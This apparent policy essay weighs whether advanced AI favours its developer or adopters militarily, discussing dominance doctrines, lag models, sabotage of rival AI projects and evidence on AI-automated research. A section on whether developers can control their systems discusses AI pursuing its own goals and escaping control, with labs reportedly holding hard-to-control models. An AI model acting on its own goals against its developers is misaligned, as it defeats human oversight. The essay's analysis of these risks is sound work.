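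A developer can gain profit or influence without gaining military advantage. When American planners used Claude against Iran, any military gain went to the United States. Anthropic received revenue but was banned the day before the war. Losing the contract later hurt the company but did not obviously weaken American forces. With Mythos, any bargaining power Anthropic gained was separate from commercial gain, because the company provided resources to national security agencies free of charge. The NSA's need for the model may have helped protect Anthropic's access to the government, but it did not restore the company's two limits to a Pentagon contract.

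The companies most clearly influence when each friendly state gets a model. Anthropic chose who received Mythos, and American and British agencies got it before most other allies. The delay could matter a great deal to an ally under cyberattack in those months, but it matters less once a competitor sells something similar.

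## Would far more capable AI favour its developer?

"Developer" here means a country whose companies build the most capable AI models. Adopters benefit at present because rivals now match the best models within months, while armed forces often take years to use new equipment well. This might change if AI systems could do AI research themselves. The first developer to build such systems might improve them faster than others could copy them, and its AI might also help its armed forces to reorganise.

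*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. The "dominance doctrine" holds that the first country or company to build superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all rivals. The "extinction doctrine" holds that nobody will be able to control such a system. Under the "replacement doctrine", AI takes over much human work but gives no country weapons that defeat everyone else.

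### How a small lead could grow

In the dominance argument, AI systems first take over most AI research, so progress no longer depends on how many experts a company can hire. They also design better chips, which eases the shortage of computing power. The leader then has them develop weapons such as drone swarms, cyberattacks and missile defences. Finally, it uses or threatens to use those weapons to stop every other country's AI programme.

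In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person, which together would match the output of a million people. They do not assume that progress would speed up a millionfold, but even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year, and they think the resulting lead could last for years or even indefinitely.

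Amadori and colleagues describe the expected result as a gap that can only grow. But a lead measured in months grows only if the follower speeds up less than the leader did. In an invented example, two countries each make one month of ordinary progress per month, and the follower is four months behind. The leader then automates its research and works ten times as fast. Four months later, the follower reaches the level at which the leader automated, and it speeds up too. By then the leader is 40 months of ordinary progress ahead. From that point:

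follower's lag in months = 4 + L ÷ f − L ÷ 10

L is how far a capability lies beyond the point of automation, in months of ordinary progress, and f is the follower's new speed. If the follower also becomes ten times as fast, the lag stays at four months for every capability. If it has fewer chips and becomes only twice as fast, its lag at L = 40 is 4 + 20 − 4 = 20 months, and the lag keeps growing as L increases.

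*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that followers would speed up quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and disclosed little about how it built the model. But competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

The American law professors Arbel and Tokson also doubt that AI research can speed itself up for long. Past results suggest that each tenfold increase in computing power brings a similar-sized improvement, so three such improvements need 1,000 times as much. They expect hardware, industry and electricity to limit progress. They wrongly say that China added more generating capacity in 2024 than the entire American grid has. Even the 540 gigawatts China added in 2025 was less than half of the American total. At that pace, though, electricity might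 hold back the United States before China.

A developer's lead could stay at four months and still matter far more than it does today if AI advanced as much in those four months as it now does in 40. But the developer would have only four months to put each new capability to use before its rival had it too.

### Can AI help an armed force to adopt AI?

AI could shorten the time a military needs to absorb a new model by writing the software that connects it to old equipment, testing plans in simulations and training staff. The best battlefield evidence comes from a much simpler system, the terminal guidance on Ukrainian drones. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, told ChinaTalk that elite pilots hit their targets up to 75 percent of the time and average pilots perhaps 15 to 20 percent. With AI guidance, he said, the hit rate is above 80 percent after about 30 minutes of training.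 New pilots otherwise need about three months of training.

Joshi's figures are rough, and some seem to come from the companies that build the guidance systems. Still, they show that AI can replace a skill soldiers would otherwise have to learn. But it can do the same for the other side once that side has the same software.

Whole armed forces are harder to change than drone pilots. The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) reports that the senior national security figures interviewed for it often considered adoption the decisive factor. One interviewee, former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, said that AI's military impact depends mainly on "the assimilation process". He compared an armed force that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

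The paper's main example is undersea sensing. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes research in this field ten times as fast. The following decade would then bring a century of progress:

10 years × 10 = 100 years

By 2040, science would reach the level we would otherwise expect in about 2130. The United States is building twelve *Columbia*-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. The last of them would not yet have had its first deployment in 2040, and its planned end of life is some fifty years before 2130.

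Submarines deter attack because they are hard to find. Their metal hulls disturb the Earth's magnetic field, and detecting that disturbance is one way to find them. Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, make extremely sensitive detectors but have to be kept very cold. Researchers are using AI to look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make such detectors easier to use at sea. Pruet and colleagues wrote in February that nobody had confirmed a breakthrough.

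Even after a breakthrough in submarine detection, a navy would have to build the detectors, spread them over large areas of ocean and learn to distinguish submarines from everything else. The discovery might also hurt its developer, because the United States, Britain, France and Russia all rely on missile submarines. An American method of finding them could eventually expose American ones, much as *Dreadnought* reduced the value of Britain's older battleships.

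Horowitz makes a broader objection in the same ChinaTalk interview as Joshi. He says the history of military innovation contradicts the assumption that a technical breakthrough is the same as government adoption. He accepts that a system equivalent to 10,000 tireless Einsteins would produce many discoveries, for example in batteries or stealth materials, but says it is hard to predict which ones. An armed force therefore cannot do much of its training and planning until a discovery is made.

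Hendrycks and colleagues fear a monopoly on superintelligence, but they also use the example of the British tank to argue that a country can make a breakthrough and still fall behind by failing to adopt it. They note that even if a superintelligence could design a complete defence against nuclear missiles, how fast a country could build it might depend on its existing industry. Both views can hold if AI makes discoveries quickly but factories are slow to turn them into weapons.

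Supporters of the dominance doctrine reply that AI will automate the factories too. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, imagines robot factories making thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. But existing factories would have to build the first robot factories, and China currently has far more capacity to make drones and their parts.

Testing also takes time. Simulations can find many faults, but the Navy needed six years after the Fire Scout's first flight to clear it for operations. AI could analyse the results of sea trials overnight, but the trials would still depend on the weather, and crews would still need time to gain experience. Software avoids most of these delays, so if far more capable AI favours its developer, the effect will probably appear first in cyber operations, intelligence and planning.

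### What would make a lead decisive?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions under which superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage. The first is that military capability improves suddenly or extremely fast. If it improves gradually, other countries can keep rough parity by running their own projects, or interfere before the leader gets too far ahead.

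The second condition is that the AI can defeat existing deterrents, above all nuclear ones. A country that can overwhelm a rival's army but cannot stop the rival's nuclear missiles still risks losing its own cities.

Katzke and Futerman distinguish superintelligence from AI that matches people at most tasks. Citing Ding and Dafoe's work on electricity, they argue that a country might benefit from the less capable kind by spreading it through its economy, whether or not it developed the technology first. On their account, adopters could keep their usual advantages for quite some time and lose them only if progress became abrupt.

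Pruet and colleagues suggest how a gradual improvement in AI could have an abrupt military effect. They consider traps, which are moves that look attractive but turn out badly several decisions later. Suppose a trap in an enemy's supply plan is visible only to someone who looks seven decisions ahead. A staff whose AI can reliably look five or six decisions ahead will still fall into it, but one whose AI can look seven ahead will avoid it and can also set such traps for others. Real enemies are less predictable than this, and looking further ahead adds little if intelligence reports are wrong.

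Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a country could subdue its rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for instance by using a cyberweapon to destroy critical infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also neutralise their nuclear weapons, giving it complete control over those rivals. Only a strategic monopoly meets Katzke and Futerman's second condition.

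A strike meant to disarm a nuclear rival would have to be almost perfect. Suppose that the rival has 100 nuclear missiles, and that each attack on one has an independent 99 percent chance of success. The probability of destroying all of them is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent

For a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, each attack would have to succeed about 99.9 percent of the time. The attacks might not be independent, because one flaw in a shared communications system could disable many missiles at once. But Arbel and Tokson point out that many American, Russian and Chinese nuclear systems are not networked and would be hard to disrupt this way. A leading country could never test the whole attack beforehand, so it would have to risk its own cities on its AI's prediction.

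The leader would then have to decide how to use its lead. Arbel and Tokson argue that a country could win the AI competition permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, likewise says in its subtitle that neither the United States nor China can achieve "true tech dominance". The United States held an atomic monopoly for four years and chose not to preserve it by force. A country with a decisive advantage in AI might make the same choice, which would give its rivals time to catch up.

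### Would rivals wait for it to happen?

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any project that threatens to produce a monopoly. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a model's training, then launch open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies, and as a last resort fire missiles at them. Large underground data centres could take three to five times as long to build as ordinary ones, and insiders or hackers could still damage them. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already exists and will deter countries from seeking a monopoly.

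Pruet and colleagues use a simple two-country case to explain when the country that is behind would attack. If AI's benefits arrive gradually, it has little reason to, because a war would leave it worse off than remaining behind. If a small lead could suddenly become decisive, attacking first looks more attractive. Expecting abrupt progress can therefore be dangerous even if the expectation is wrong.

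Katzke and Futerman identify three situations in which a country could race to build superintelligence without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, the project might stay secret, or rivals might believe they can win. In their view, a project that large probably could not be kept secret. A rival that believes it can win must be close behind, so the leader cannot be sure of winning either. Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries should prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to.

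Horowitz is much less convinced that anyone would strike first. To justify an attack, he says, a government would have to believe that advanced AI arrives at a single moment, that coming second is worthless, and that it knows exactly what to hit and when. He doubts all three. A government with even slight doubts would probably try to catch up instead of starting a war with a nuclear power.

He also thinks people overestimate how easy cyber sabotage is. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, was very hard to carry out. AI companies' networks are difficult targets too, partly because people constantly test them with attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues may therefore be too confident that sabotage would stop a determined leader. Since they wrote, American and Chinese companies have kept releasing stronger models. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that nobody has yet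 come close enough to a monopoly to provoke an attack.

Theft may be a more practical response. Hendrycks and colleagues think companies cannot realistically protect their models from a superpower's spies. A stolen model would cut the diffusion lag for that generation almost to zero, making a long monopoly less plausible. Theft would help less if the leader's research moved so fast that the model was out of date within weeks.

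### Could the developer control its own system?

All of this assumes that the developer can control the AI it has built. An AI that pursued its own goals would give its developer no strategic advantage, however powerful it was. Hendrycks and colleagues think that if a country let AI systems design their own successors at full speed, losing control would be "highly likely and the default". Current safeguards are only moderately reliable, and nobody can safely rehearse the later stages of that process.

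Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is. They argue that the two dangers arise together, because progress rapid enough to produce a decisive advantage is also the most likely to escape control. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would threaten its own developer too.

Caution could let rivals catch up, because careful human review of each step would slow AI research towards human speed. Arbel and Tokson quote Hegseth as saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning an imperfect match between an AI's goals and those of its users. But an armed force that rushes a system into use may have to withdraw it after a failure. Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly already have internal models that they find hard to control. A country whose best models are hard to control could have the most capable AI in the world without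 its armed forces gaining anything from it.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI wrote more than 75 percent of Google DeepMind's production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), released in October, reports that the share of code changes made largely by AI rose from about 44 percent in April to 91 percent in September. Yet about 88 percent of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

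Google reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed the higher score to more computing power and organisational investment.

A lab can automate most of its programming without speeding up much overall, because researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for chips and interpret results. If AI makes a share p of the work k times as fast, then:

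overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ k)

Suppose programming takes up 40 percent of research time and AI makes it ten times as fast. Research as a whole then becomes only about 1.6 times as fast. To make research ten times as fast overall, AI would have to speed up at least 90 percent of the work, however quickly it did its part.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times in an interview on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent progress and faster releases. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs by itself.

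His remarks do not necessarily contradict the October report. AI can contribute a lot to research while progress continues at its old pace, for example if research is also getting harder. The lab may also have sped up after it collected the data for the report. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but this is weak evidence of faster research because the models differ partly in how they trade speed against depth. The October figures deserve more weight than an executive's general description of his own products.

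Other companies expect a larger change. Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, reproduced a statement signed by senior figures at several leading labs, including the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. It says that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", but that it is hard to predict how much this will speed up progress. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace. Companies have an interest in making their technology sound powerful, but that interest does not easily explain a request for tools to slow it down.

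Forecasts for advanced AI have also moved earlier. The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes scenarios about advanced AI, forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software work. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group shortened its forecasts slightly in its next update.

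It then shortened them sharply in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November. All the authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the author who expected it soonest had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

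Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research. Google's report suggests otherwise for a different lab, and both could be right. In late 2026, AI clearly does a large and growing share of the work of building AI, but the evidence that this has made progress faster is mixed. Released models also don't show that it has widened the American lead, since Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only two to three months behind in November and December.

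### The timing model with faster research

The table starts from the timing model's short-lag case and changes one number at a time. It uses the 20-month lag from the example of the follower with fewer chips and assumes AI can cut absorption time to a quarter. All the numbers are invented.

| Case | Lag | Developer's time to effective use | Rival's time to effective use | Developer's period of sole effective use |
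|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original short-lag case | 4 | 24 | 12 | −8 months |
| Longer lag only | 20 | 24 | 12 | 8 months |
| Developer absorbs faster, lag unchanged | 4 | 6 | 12 | 10 months |
| Longer lag and faster developer | 20 | 6 | 12 | 26 months |
| The same, but AI also helps the rival to absorb | 20 | 6 | 3 | 17 months |
| The same, but both must first build new weapons | 20 | 42 | 21 | −1 month |

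In the last row, the developer spends 36 months building the weapons and 6 months absorbing them, while a rival with more factories spends 18 and 3. The rival therefore finishes a month earlier, despite starting 20 months behind in AI. For software, which needs no new factories, the developer keeps a 17-month lead.

If automated research helps the leading developer more than its followers, the lag between the best American and Chinese models should rise above its past average of seven months over several generations of models, on private tests as well as public ones. A single high reading would be weak evidence, because the lag depends on when it is measured.

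Capability inside the labs should rise faster than before with the same computing power and staff. The share of code changes that need human help should fall well below Google's 88 percent. Outsiders cannot see much of this unless companies publish it, and companies may not have released their most important models.

Faster absorption would be easiest to see in exercises. An armed force could record how long its units take to perform measurably better against the same opponent with each new model, and check whether that time falls from years to months. It could also record how long it takes to produce several thousand working copies of an AI-designed weapon.

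Pruet and colleagues propose two measures of computing power that would help here. "National Inference Compute" is the rate at which a country can produce AI output of a given quality. "Compute Mobilization Latency" is how long the country's computing power takes to be ready after the government decides to use it for a national purpose. A country with vast commercial data centres could produce AI output at a high rate but be slow to mobilize that capacity. In a crisis, it might lose much of its lead to a rival that had fewer chips but had already connected them to its armed forces.
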